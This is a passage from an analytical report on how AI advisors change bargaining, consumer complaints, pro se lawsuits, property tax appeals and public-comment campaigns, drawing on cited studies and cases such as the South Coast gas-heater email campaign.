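None of these experiments measured the results of a treaty, a wage agreement or a local development deal. They suggest which political tasks AI could help with, but not how much it would change what each side gets. The evidence here on political talks is descriptive, and the effects on bargaining power are inferred from games and markets.

At a large international conference, a small country may have a handful of diplomats while a large one has dozens or more. If eight working groups meet at once, a delegation of three misses at least five of them. An AI advisor could read and translate the drafts from all eight, point out changes that affect the country and suggest amendments. This should help small delegations most, since large ones already have staff to do it. The small delegation could still attend only three meetings at once, but the advisor can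 help it choose which ones. That choice can matter a great deal in talks that require consensus, because a country that is present can object before a text is adopted.

Large delegations can also use AI to propose more amendments, which gives everyone else more to read. A small delegation without AI would then fall further behind. It might have good reason not to use AI, such as not wanting to share its negotiating position with a foreign technology company. A delegation that does use AI can't assume the model is neutral either, because models from different companies favoured buyers or sellers to different degrees even when given the same instructions.

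Zhu, Thain and colleagues note that AI has reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Real diplomats also have to persuade a parliament or ministry at home to accept a deal, and they meet the same people again in later negotiations.

In wage negotiations, every pound workers gain in raises costs the employer a pound, but other terms can be worth more to workers than they cost the employer. If a better shift pattern is worth £100,000 to workers and costs the employer £40,000, agreeing to it creates £60,000 of value for the two sides to divide. AI could help either side find such trades by estimating the cost of many possible packages. The employer has an advantage here because it has the payroll records, which the union may have to ask for.

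A union's ability to hold out depends on its strike fund and on whether its members will stop work, and AI helps less with these. An AI advisor can tell a delegate to be patient, but members still have to pay rent during a strike. Knowing what a fair wage would be is of limited use to a union that can't put pressure on the employer, just as knowing the wholesale price was of limited use to the potato farmers who had no other buyer.

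Collective bargaining can pass the benefits of AI on to workers who don't use it. If a union uses AI to negotiate a better contract, everyone the contract covers gets the better terms. Employees who negotiate their pay individually each depend on their own skill and tools.

AI could also make it more attractive for employers and property developers to bargain with people individually. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart has used AI delegates to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which would take human negotiators far too long. An employer could use the same approach to make a separate offer to every worker, as could a developer with every household. Each person would then negotiate alone with an organisation that knows what it has offered everyone else, and those most willing to accept a low offer might be people who don't use AI and don't know what others got.

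A residents' group that negotiates with a developer as one body avoids this problem. AI could help such a group check the developer's figures or propose a trade, such as accepting a taller building in return for a playground, without paying a consultant. But someone has to tell the AI what the residents want. If results depend on who writes the instructions, as they did in the used-car experiment, the group may end up pressing for what matters most to its most confident AI user, which may be parking rather than the playground.

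## Complaints, appeals and lawsuits by individuals

Many people with a grievance against a bank, tax office or employer have no residents' group behind them and nothing to bargain with. They can complain, appeal or sue, but someone else decides the outcome. AI advisors make complaints, appeals and lawsuits easier to start. They probably help people get relief from financial companies, but researchers have found no sign that they help people win in US federal courts. Claims by AI users can also make non-users wait longer or pay more tax.

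### From grievance to decision

Suppose a woman's credit report still shows a $600 debt she has paid off. She has to notice the error, learn who handles such complaints, find proof that she paid and write an account of what happened. In the United States she can send it to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a regulator that requires companies to respond. The company may correct the record, pay her something or explain why it will do neither. If she isn't satisfied, she can sue, but she will then probably face a lawyer.

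A person with a complaint against a company can ask an AI advisor what their rights are, where to complain and whether the company's reply makes sense. The advisor can also turn their notes into a letter, but it can't find a bank statement that they threw away.

AI tools already seem to be helping some people find the right office for their complaints. The European Ombudsman (2026), which deals with complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before. The office believes this is partly because AI tools suggest it to people looking for help.

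AI has made the most visible difference in how people write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 recent surges in demand for public services that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI. In 87% of them, AI helped people produce sophisticated text with little effort. People did almost everything else by hand, so nearly all the cases involved AI advisors rather than AI delegates. The collection may overstate how much of the help is with writing, however, because officials can spot AI prose more easily than other kinds of AI help.

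In purely financial terms, a claim is worth making if

chance of success × value of winning > cost of claiming

Suppose a claim for a $200 refund has a 40% chance of success, so it is worth $80 on average. Someone who needs three hours to write the complaint, and values each hour at $30, won't bother, because the time is worth $90 to them. If AI cuts the work to one hour, they give up only $30 worth of time and the claim becomes worthwhile. If AI also raises the chance of success to 47%, the average value of the claim rises by only $14. For people who would otherwise give up, saving effort can therefore matter more than writing a better complaint.

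### Complaints to financial companies

The best evidence that AI improves a complaint's chances comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 of them from March 2015 to March 2024. A commercial detection program estimated the likelihood that AI had helped write each one. Almost no complaints scored 99% or more before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but 9.8% did by March 2024. A second detector agreed with the first 94.1% of the time.

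Among complaints sent after ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief in 49.3% of those with an AI-writing score of at least 99%, compared with 39.9% of those scoring 5% or less. Relief could be money or something else of value, such as a loan change that lets a borrower keep a home. The comparison excludes complaints with scores in between, which may include many that people wrote themselves and then polished with AI.

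This gap of 9.4 percentage points doesn't measure how much AI helped, because AI users may have had different problems or been different kinds of people. Shin and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, the method behind the rainfall comparison in the broadband study. Here the method requires a factor that makes people more likely to use AI but doesn't otherwise affect whether they get relief.

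Shin and colleagues estimated how AI affects a complainant's chance of relief using two features of the complainant's ZIP code, measured before ChatGPT existed. One was the share of households with internet access, because people who are online can use a chatbot more easily. The other was the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, because people who find English difficult have more reason to want writing help. Complaints from ZIP codes with higher shares were more likely to be AI-written. The resulting estimate is that AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

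Either feature might affect relief in some other way. For example, people in areas with many Spanish speakers might have different financial problems or use different banks. The researchers adjusted for local income, education and employment, the financial product, the type of problem and the meaning of the complaint's text. But their main model doesn't adjust for which company received the complaint, and some companies may give relief more readily than others.

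They also examined 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Neither feature predicted relief then, so a long-standing difference between areas is an unlikely explanation. The test can't rule out something that changed when AI arrived. For example, AI may have led people in some areas to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases may have been stronger or weaker than usual.

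The size of the effect is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. The two features predict AI use only loosely, so an estimate based on them alone would normally have a wide margin of error. Some of the precision probably comes from the mathematical form of the model. In a separate check, relief rose by about 5.7 points more in areas that took up AI than in areas that never did. If that figure covers all complaints from those areas, AI-written complaints can't account for it, because they made up less than a tenth of the total, and an effect of 6.9 points on each would raise an area's overall rate by less than one point. Something else may have changed in those areas too.

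Three experiments avoid these problems by keeping the facts of each complaint the same. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Each rated several complaints, drawn at random from a mix of originals and versions that ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional.

| Participants | Effect of ChatGPT editing on the rating |
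|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | 0.31 higher |
| 303 people with experience in finance | 0.32 higher |
| 406 people with experience in finance, original and edited versions of similar length | 0.17 higher |

In a pilot study, participants rated complaints that had won money only about 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than complaints that hadn't. The effects of editing alone were between a third and three-fifths as large as that difference. No money was at stake, and participants didn't know which complaints AI had edited. A company that suspects AI edited a complaint might be less generous.

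Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer". AI-written complaints first became common in ZIP codes where more people spoke another language at home, but had spread more evenly by 2024. Their model also suggests that, without AI, the people who used it would have been slightly less likely to get relief than otherwise similar people who didn't. These results are encouraging, but the language data describe ZIP codes, so a complaint from an area with many Spanish speakers may come from someone who speaks only English. The study also covers only people who complained, so it can't show whether AI narrowed the gap between them and people who never did.

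### Lawsuits without a lawyer

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share brought by pro se plaintiffs, who sue without a lawyer, rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. The share was nearly flat before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year and reached 22.3% in the last quarter studied. That is roughly the pattern to expect from a tool that more people use each year.

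Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found nearly the same rise, but they used many of the same court records, so their result doesn't independently confirm it. Pro se cases averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, while the number of people defending themselves fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights and employment discrimination. Patent and product liability cases changed little. Cases handled by lawyers didn't decline, so there is no clear sign that people were replacing lawyers with chatbots.

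AI text also became more common. Cohen-Sasson looked for three signs of it: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses and a varied vocabulary. In the two large categories of case where pro se filing had grown most, he estimates that AI drafting was visible in 13.9% of pro se complaints that didn't use a standard court form, after subtracting the share of older complaints that showed the same signs. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 complaints from each year, including complaints by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026.

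None of this shows that AI caused the extra lawsuits, and neither study claims that it does. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen. Pro se filings grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession and long before ChatGPT. The recent increase is far larger. In 2025, filings were 79% above their earlier average. But economic hardship would also produce more disputes over foreclosure and consumer credit, two of the areas where Shah and Levy found growth. AI probably contributed, though nobody has measured how much.

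Cohen-Sasson also compared pro se complaints with and without signs of AI, all filed after ChatGPT's release and none on a court form.

| | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver because of low income | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
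| Plaintiff won, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The differences in fee waivers and wins could easily be due to chance. The 6.4% win rate, for example, is three wins out of 47. The higher dismissal rate is less likely to be due to chance, but it covers only cases that have ended, which may exaggerate the gap. AI text became more common over time, so the cases with signs of it are newer on average, and a new case that has already ended probably ended quickly.

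Shah and Levy reduce this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish, and they found that outcomes for pro se litigants as a whole had changed little. Of the cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. The two studies are compatible, because if about a sixth of complaints show signs of AI and are 7.5 points more likely to fail, they would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point.

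Even at a constant success rate, more lawsuits mean more people get something. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Complaints with signs of AI were also more likely to come from first-time filers, so serial litigants can't have filed them all.

The poorest plaintiffs seem to have gained less. The share of pro se plaintiffs with fee waivers fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Combined with Cohen-Sasson's filing counts, this implies that quarterly filings still rose by about 31% among plaintiffs with waivers, compared with about 72% among those without.

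### Why polish may help with a company but not a judge

A company can give a customer $50 because her complaint looks credible or because arguing would cost more, without deciding whether the law entitles her to the money. A judge has to decide that, and the other side's lawyer will point out whatever is missing from the claim. In a US federal court, a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and legal citations can't replace missing facts. The complaints with signs of AI contained about 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others.

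People without legal training may not know which facts matter. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that standard tests of legal AI miss this problem because experts have already tidied up the questions. People who represent themselves in court may leave out an important date, bury it in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. An AI advisor that does well on an exam question may therefore do much worse with their accounts, and still write a convincing document.

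People who rely on AI for legal help may do worse against a skilled opponent. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal problems. Users reported a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% where the other side had one. These are unverified stories from people who chose to post, and disputes involving lawyers may be harder anyway. Still, David's success against his landlord may not predict how a lawsuit against a large company would go.

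The court studies also mix two effects that the complaint experiments separate. AI can improve a given person's complaint, and it can bring in people with weaker cases. Suppose 100 people would have sued anyway, and AI raises the number who avoid dismissal from 45 to 50. If AI also leads another 50 people to sue, and only 10 of them avoid dismissal, the overall rate falls from 45% to 40%, even though AI has hurt nobody's chances and 60 people now avoid dismissal. Cohen-Sasson suggests that weaker cases reach court because drafting takes less effort and chatbots tend to agree with their users. A lawyer might have advised some of these people not to sue.

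Law360 Pulse describes how differently such cases can go. Nan Zhong, a Google manager who speaks English as a second language, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before using AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son. In one case, he partly defeated the university's motion to dismiss. In Ohio, a woman filed five or six long versions of her complaint, and the court threw out her case. The defence lawyer thinks she used AI and would have recovered something with a lawyer's help.

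### Longer queues

Other people's claims don't always hurt someone who claims without AI. If a bank refunds one customer's mistaken $30 fee, the next customer can still get her own refund. If enough people complain, the bank may stop charging the fee, which helps customers who never wrote in. But people without AI could lose out if complaint handlers came to expect polished letters, or if a company set aside a fixed sum for goodwill payments. Shin and colleagues couldn't observe how companies were adapting.

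People who use the same tribunal or ombudsman share a limited amount of staff time. Suppose a tribunal decides 100 cases a week and starts receiving 110. After a year it has 520 extra cases waiting, and a new claimant waits about five weeks longer. Longer submissions can also increase waiting times. If a third of cases take 30% longer because there is more to read, a tribunal that used to decide 100 a week will decide about 91. Someone who sends one clear page without using an AI advisor then waits longer because other people send 50 pages.

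The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026), which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free, estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to as many as 35% of replies to its initial assessments. It thinks AI can help vulnerable people and those with language barriers present their cases fairly. But it reports that some replies are very long or cite laws and past decisions that don't exist, and that checking them takes staff away from other people's cases. Heavy AI users also tend to stick to their position and ask an ombudsman for a final decision more often.

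Professional representatives also add to the workload. Some, who can take up to 30% of a customer's award, have sent about 200 pages in reply to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. South Africa's financial ombud told The Citizen that financial institutions use AI to reply too (*AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*), so each side may write more in response to the other.

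Rising complaint numbers alone are weak evidence that AI is causing the increase. Between January and March 2026, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received over 30,000 complaints, 23% more than a year earlier, and it told Capital Brief that consumers were using AI more. But Insurance Business' *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025* reports that the most common problem in 2025 was slow claims handling. Compensation and refunds rose by 120% that year while complaints rose by 14%, so many of these people evidently had good reason to complain.

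The strongest claims about AI and appeals come from Germany. Schmitz and colleagues report that some social courts there, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. People who lose a benefit now find it easier to challenge the decision, though there is no evidence that they win more often.

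US federal courts have coped better so far. In the 54 districts with full data, the number of case-record entries in the first 180 days of pro se lawsuits rose by 158% per court. This is because there were many more cases and each had about 38% more filings, orders and other entries. Yet the share of pro se cases that finished within 180 days was about the same as before the pandemic. Courts may be finding ways to work faster, or delays may appear later.

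The way an institution responds can also hurt people who don't use AI. For example, they may have to pay a fee that exists only because others used it. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already made it harder to submit claims or requests in 14 of the 84 cases they studied. Fees, identity checks and compulsory appointments most discourage poorer people and those who struggle with computers.

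### Property tax and other fixed totals

If a town needs to raise a set amount of property tax, a successful appeal by one household leaves more for the others to pay. Suppose 100 equal homes owe $100,000 between them, or $1,000 each. Half the owners appeal and win a 10% cut in their assessed value. The town still needs $100,000, so it raises the tax rate. The owners who appealed then pay about $947 each, and the other 50 pay about $1,053. In total, about $2,630 of the tax has moved from the owners who appealed to those who didn't.

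If a share s of equal homes wins a cut of c, the bill for a home that doesn't appeal is

original bill ÷ (1 − s × c)

| Share of homes that win a 10% cut | Bill after a successful appeal | Bill without an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $1,000 |
| 10% | $909 | $1,010 |
| 50% | $947 | $1,053 |
| 90% | $989 | $1,099 |
| 99% | $999 | $1,110 |

The few owners who appeal early save the most. Once nearly everyone appeals, owners who won their appeals are again paying about $1,000 and have also spent time on the paperwork, while the last household that doesn't appeal pays 11% more than at the start. If the town instead keeps its tax rate unchanged, appeals reduce its revenue, and residents may lose services.

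The homes in this example are equal, so the appeals make the tax less fair. If the town had overvalued the homes of the owners who won, the same appeals would make the tax fairer. The effect on fairness therefore depends on whether the people who appeal were paying too much.

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, property tax appeals moved nearly $2 billion of tax from businesses to homeowners over three years, according to *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025). The county's treasurer, Maria Pappas, reached this figure by estimating what bills would have been without appeals. Businesses appealed about 64% of the time and homeowners 27%, according to The Real Deal (2025).

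Rich and poor homeowners differed even more. Citizen Newspaper Group reports from the study that those in the highest-income areas appealed 46% of the time and those in the lowest-income areas 11%. Dividing by the 27% average for all homeowners gives representation ratios of about 1.7 and 0.4. Appeals raised residential bills by about 5% in high-income areas and 10% in low-income ones. In Axios' *Property taxes hit low-income areas hard* (2025), a member of the board that hears appeals replies that the board cut assessments because the county assessor had been setting them too high. Even if she is right, owners who were overcharged but didn't appeal did not have their assessments corrected.

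These appeals date from 2021 to 2023, so AI can't have had much to do with most of them. Cheap help could narrow the gap if people in poorer areas used it as readily as others. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with 645 households in Dallas County, Texas (*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, 2026). All the households got a website with personal information, instructions and evidence for an appeal. A randomly chosen half also got an AI chatbot, and 78% of these households used it.

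The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. Both groups already had the evidence and instructions, so its main benefit seems to have been helping people judge whether and how to use them. The gain was smaller for less-advantaged households, although Holz and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The chatbot may therefore have widened the gap between these households and better-off ones, even though both had access to it.

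If every appeal in the 100-home example won a 10% cut, an increase in the share of households appealing from 41.4% to 50.5% would raise the bill of a household that doesn't appeal from $1,043 to $1,053. The trial measured only whether people appealed, so the effect on other bills could be smaller. The households in the trial also came from a postcard campaign, and people who ignore postcards about their taxes may gain even less from a chatbot.

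People also use AI outside trials. In a companion survey, 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent said they had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT. Objections to property valuations in the Netherlands are among the more serious surges that Schmitz and colleagues attribute to AI. Companies had been collecting fees for filing objections on owners' behalf, and the government has restricted this for certain types of request.

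People claiming benefits can also end up competing for a fixed total. Governments often budget on the assumption that well under 100% of entitled people will receive a benefit. If AI helps many more people claim, they get money they were already legally entitled to. But if the budget doesn't grow, the government may reduce payments or narrow eligibility. People who had always claimed without AI would then get less, and some who had not yet claimed might no longer qualify.

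People who don't appeal are unlikely to start just because others do. In *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* (2025), Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner told some homeowners how often similar households appealed their property taxes, and others how often the richest 1% did. Neither fact affected whether homeowners appealed, though learning about the richest made people think the system less fair. Homeowners did respond to information about how much they could expect to save by appealing.

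## Letters, public comments and campaigns aimed at officials

People write to legislators and comment on proposed rules to change decisions that affect everybody, whereas a property tax appeal is meant to correct one household's bill. Officials have wide discretion over how much weight to give these letters and comments. AI makes both much easier to produce. It can help one person write a better letter, or help an organisation with a large mailing list produce thousands of letters that all look different.

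### What AI does for a campaign

A campaign has to notice that a decision is coming, find people who care about it, and get them to write before the deadline. AI can help at every stage. It can read each new agenda or draft rule and flag the parts that matter to a particular group, which few volunteers have time to do. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026. In the 558 proposals used to test AI models, people commented on an average of 46% of the provisions, while the models covered between 78% and 99%. A company that has AI read every proposal can therefore press for changes to details that nobody else has noticed.

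AI can also disguise a mass mailing. Officials recognise form letters by their identical wording, and software can group them automatically. Spangher and colleagues grouped letters this way so that a campaign's template wouldn't count as thousands of separate opinions. If AI rewords each letter, the software may no longer group them.

Campaign firms can also test messages. *Message Testing for Advocacy* (2025), a guide from the American campaign company CiviClick, recommends trying emails, text messages and phone scripts on small groups before sending the best version to everyone. Software can then repeat the campaign at each committee stage, when volunteers might have lost interest.

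An individual gains less than an organisation from sending more letters. Suppose a letter takes an hour to write and AI cuts this to five minutes. A resident could now send twelve letters in the same time, but the official would still hear from only one resident. An organisation can get letters from more people. If it contacts 500,000 people, and 1% would write their own letter but 4% would approve a ready-made one, it gets 20,000 letters instead of 5,000 by offering ready-made letters. Ready-made letters existed long before AI, but officials could easily recognise them.

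Individuals have more to gain from the quality of their comments than from the quantity. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that US law focuses on the substance of the arguments and doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. One well-argued comment can therefore achieve more than a thousand identical ones. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to the provisions that agencies later changed or added. Agencies had used the commenter's wording in 11% of the matches with changed provisions and 26% of those with added ones, though some may have been planning to write much the same thing anyway.

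Companies and law firms already know which arguments agencies have to answer. In the same data, 63% of industry comments were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' comments were mainly about legal authority, while individuals' concerns were spread across pollution, health, fairness and many other issues. Nearly 10% of individuals' comments were technical, compared with 30% of all comments. An AI advisor could help a nurse find the paragraph that affects her ward and explain the problem in terms the agency has to address, which she might previously have needed a lawyer to do.

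She would still have to supply the facts. When Spangher and colleagues asked AI models to comment on proposed rules without giving them such facts, only 18 to 30% of the models' points matched one that a real commenter had made. A CiviClick press release cites a survey in which 79% of congressional staff said personal stories from constituents would help them, but only 18% received them regularly. The company sells help with collecting such stories, so it has an interest in the result. Still, anyone can tell their own story without paying a campaign firm.

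### The South Coast vote

The best-known campaign of this kind concerned gas heaters in Southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules, developed over nearly two years, that would have charged manufacturers between $50 and $500 for each gas furnace or water heater sold. The rules also set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036. People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The agency estimated that the rules would eventually prevent six tons of smog-forming pollution a day and about 2,500 early deaths.

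The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5 and sent it back to a committee.

The emails came through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

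CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, describes the campaign as ordinary but large. The company contacted more than half a million people in the region, so roughly 4% of them agreed to write if every email was genuine. Klink says the agency had done a poor job of telling residents what the rules would cost, and the campaign made it easy for them to object.

Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and several appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the named senders and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names.

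Three people's names were therefore probably used without their knowledge, but five replies are too few to show much about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share who didn't know about their letters could be from about 15% to 95%. The five may also be atypical, since someone surprised to learn of a letter in their name has more reason to reply.

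Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails. The Los Angeles Times said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied using it in this campaign, but confirmed that his company offers AI to personalise messages. An environmental campaigner who supported the rules told Takemura he was highly skeptical of the denial. Many later accounts nevertheless describe the emails as AI-generated.

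It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". But Klink has a professional interest in saying so, and board members had other reasons to hesitate. Almost 40 local governments and 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and in 2023 an appeals court had struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. About 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Two members switching sides would have reversed the result, so a modest influence could have been enough, but there is no way to know how the board would have voted without the emails.

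Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they would have come from about 0.1% of the district's residents. Those who stood to gain most, such as children who might otherwise develop asthma, were unlikely to write in.

A similar but much smaller dispute followed around San Francisco. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent regulators at least 85 emails questioning a rule on gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for the emails. Staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the campaign, though the council did not say what the money was for. At least ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never agreed to the messages sent in their names.

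### Investigations and new laws

Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. The group, an environmental organization that supported the rules, sent the letter. Takemura reported in spring 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. The air district was considering checking senders more aggressively and using a secure website for comments.

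The legislature acted faster. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, citing the South Coast emails as evidence that machines could drown out real people. According to a CalMatters transcript, he asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 residents receiving up to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0 in August 2026. The governor signed it on 30 September.

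Under *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026), AI systems don't count as a "person" or "member of the public" in California's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review. The bill also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, as long as they don't contact agencies much more often than an ordinary person would.

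Lawmakers added that last protection after two civil liberties groups objected. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) sets out their concerns. Oakland Privacy pointed out that Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias, so an agency might have to invade commenters' privacy to find out who used AI. The First Amendment Coalition feared that officials could ignore a request by declaring that a machine had sent it. The committee wasn't sure what the bill would change, because no agency was treating AI systems as people.

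SB 1159 may not cover the campaign that inspired it. If Clevinger is right that nobody used AI, the ban on using AI to impersonate people wouldn't apply. The law also lets agencies identify AI-generated content with tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they may not help with emails.

Another new law, AB 1736, targets deception whether or not it involves AI. According to a summary from the California State Assembly (2026), it bars organisations that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or opposition, and from writing to state officials in someone's name without permission. This is closer to what critics accuse the gas campaign of doing. But the summary refers to state officials, and the South Coast district is a regional agency, so AB 1736 may not cover it either.

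### What a letter tells an official

Fake comments were a problem before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including most of the more than 8.5 million submitted by contractors for the broadband industry, as California Legislature's *AB 1736* recounts. Until September 2026, the federal comment website let anyone claim to speak for up to 999,999 people and added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. News outlets also reported 500,000 comments on a rule about research grants, but the real number was about 164,000.

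AI creates a problem even when every letter is genuine. A letter that takes an hour to write shows that the sender cares, because few people spend an hour on something that hardly bothers them. A letter that takes a minute shows much less. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a letter writer feels strongly:

share who feel strongly × chance that they write ÷ share of everyone who writes

Suppose a council wants to close a library in a town of 2,000 adults. One in ten feels strongly about it, and the rest care only a little. If a letter takes an hour to write, 30% of the people with strong feelings send one, and 1% of the others do. The council then gets 60 letters from the first group and 18 from the second, so about 77% of the letters come from people who feel strongly.

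Now suppose half the town uses AI, with the same mix of opinions in each half. Writing takes AI users a minute, so 60% of those with strong feelings write, as do 20% of those without.

| | Letters from people with strong feelings | Letters from everyone else | Chance that a letter shows strong feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Half use AI: letters from non-users | 30 | 9 | 77% |
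| Half use AI: letters from users | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Half use AI: all letters | 90 | 189 | 32% |

If councillors could tell which letters were written with AI, they would give a non-user's letter the same weight as before. If they can't, they should assume there is a 32% chance that the writer of any given letter feels strongly. This gives AI users slightly too much credit and non-users less than half of what they deserve. A non-user who spent an hour on a letter loses influence because other people spent a minute on theirs. This is a spillover even if they all want the library to stay open.

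Researchers tested early on whether officials can tell AI letters from human ones. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent roughly 32,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model that is now very outdated, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to about 17% of the human emails and 15% of the AI ones. But the experiment measured replies, not votes, and legislators in 2020 had little reason to suspect that a machine had written to them.

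AI-written letters have probably become no easier to distinguish from human ones by style. Spangher and colleagues found that 65 to 80% of the stylistic features in AI-written comments, such as citing market trends, also appeared in real comments on the same rule. The substance differed much more. Officials might therefore do better to look for facts that only a local person would know than for suspiciously smooth prose, although a local person can also give those facts to an AI advisor.

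### Evidence from job applications

Employers have already faced a similar loss of information. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied programmers who applied for short jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant submits a price and a written proposal. Before AI, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to do the job well. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as charging $26 less, when prices ranged from $30 to $250.

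Real data from a job website show the same pattern as the library example. After AI writing tools spread, employers gave tailored proposals much less weight, and those proposals no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among applicants who used the website's own AI tool, the more tailored proposals came from people who had put in less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written proposals carried no information. The most able fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulation results, not observed changes in hiring.

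Another study of the same website suggests that employers can adapt. In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye found that AI made cover letters less informative, but they found no evidence that it affected overall hiring rates or wages. The computer scientist Narayanan reports in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* that they also found the link between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 51%, and that employers paid more attention to applicants' previous work.

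Officials have no work history to check when a stranger writes to them, so they may pay more attention to people they already know, such as local business owners and heads of large charities. They could also give more weight to actions that still take effort, like attending a meeting. But that would favour people with free time, and speakers at local meetings were unrepresentative long before AI.

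Government buyers are having the same trouble as employers. Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, reports that AI-generated answers have inundated them when they ask companies what products exist before deciding what to buy. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) notes that some agencies are also considering systems to screen out public comments that AI may have written. That would hurt people who used an AI advisor because they find writing difficult, as well as anyone whose own writing the software mistook for a machine's.

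### When AI reads the comments
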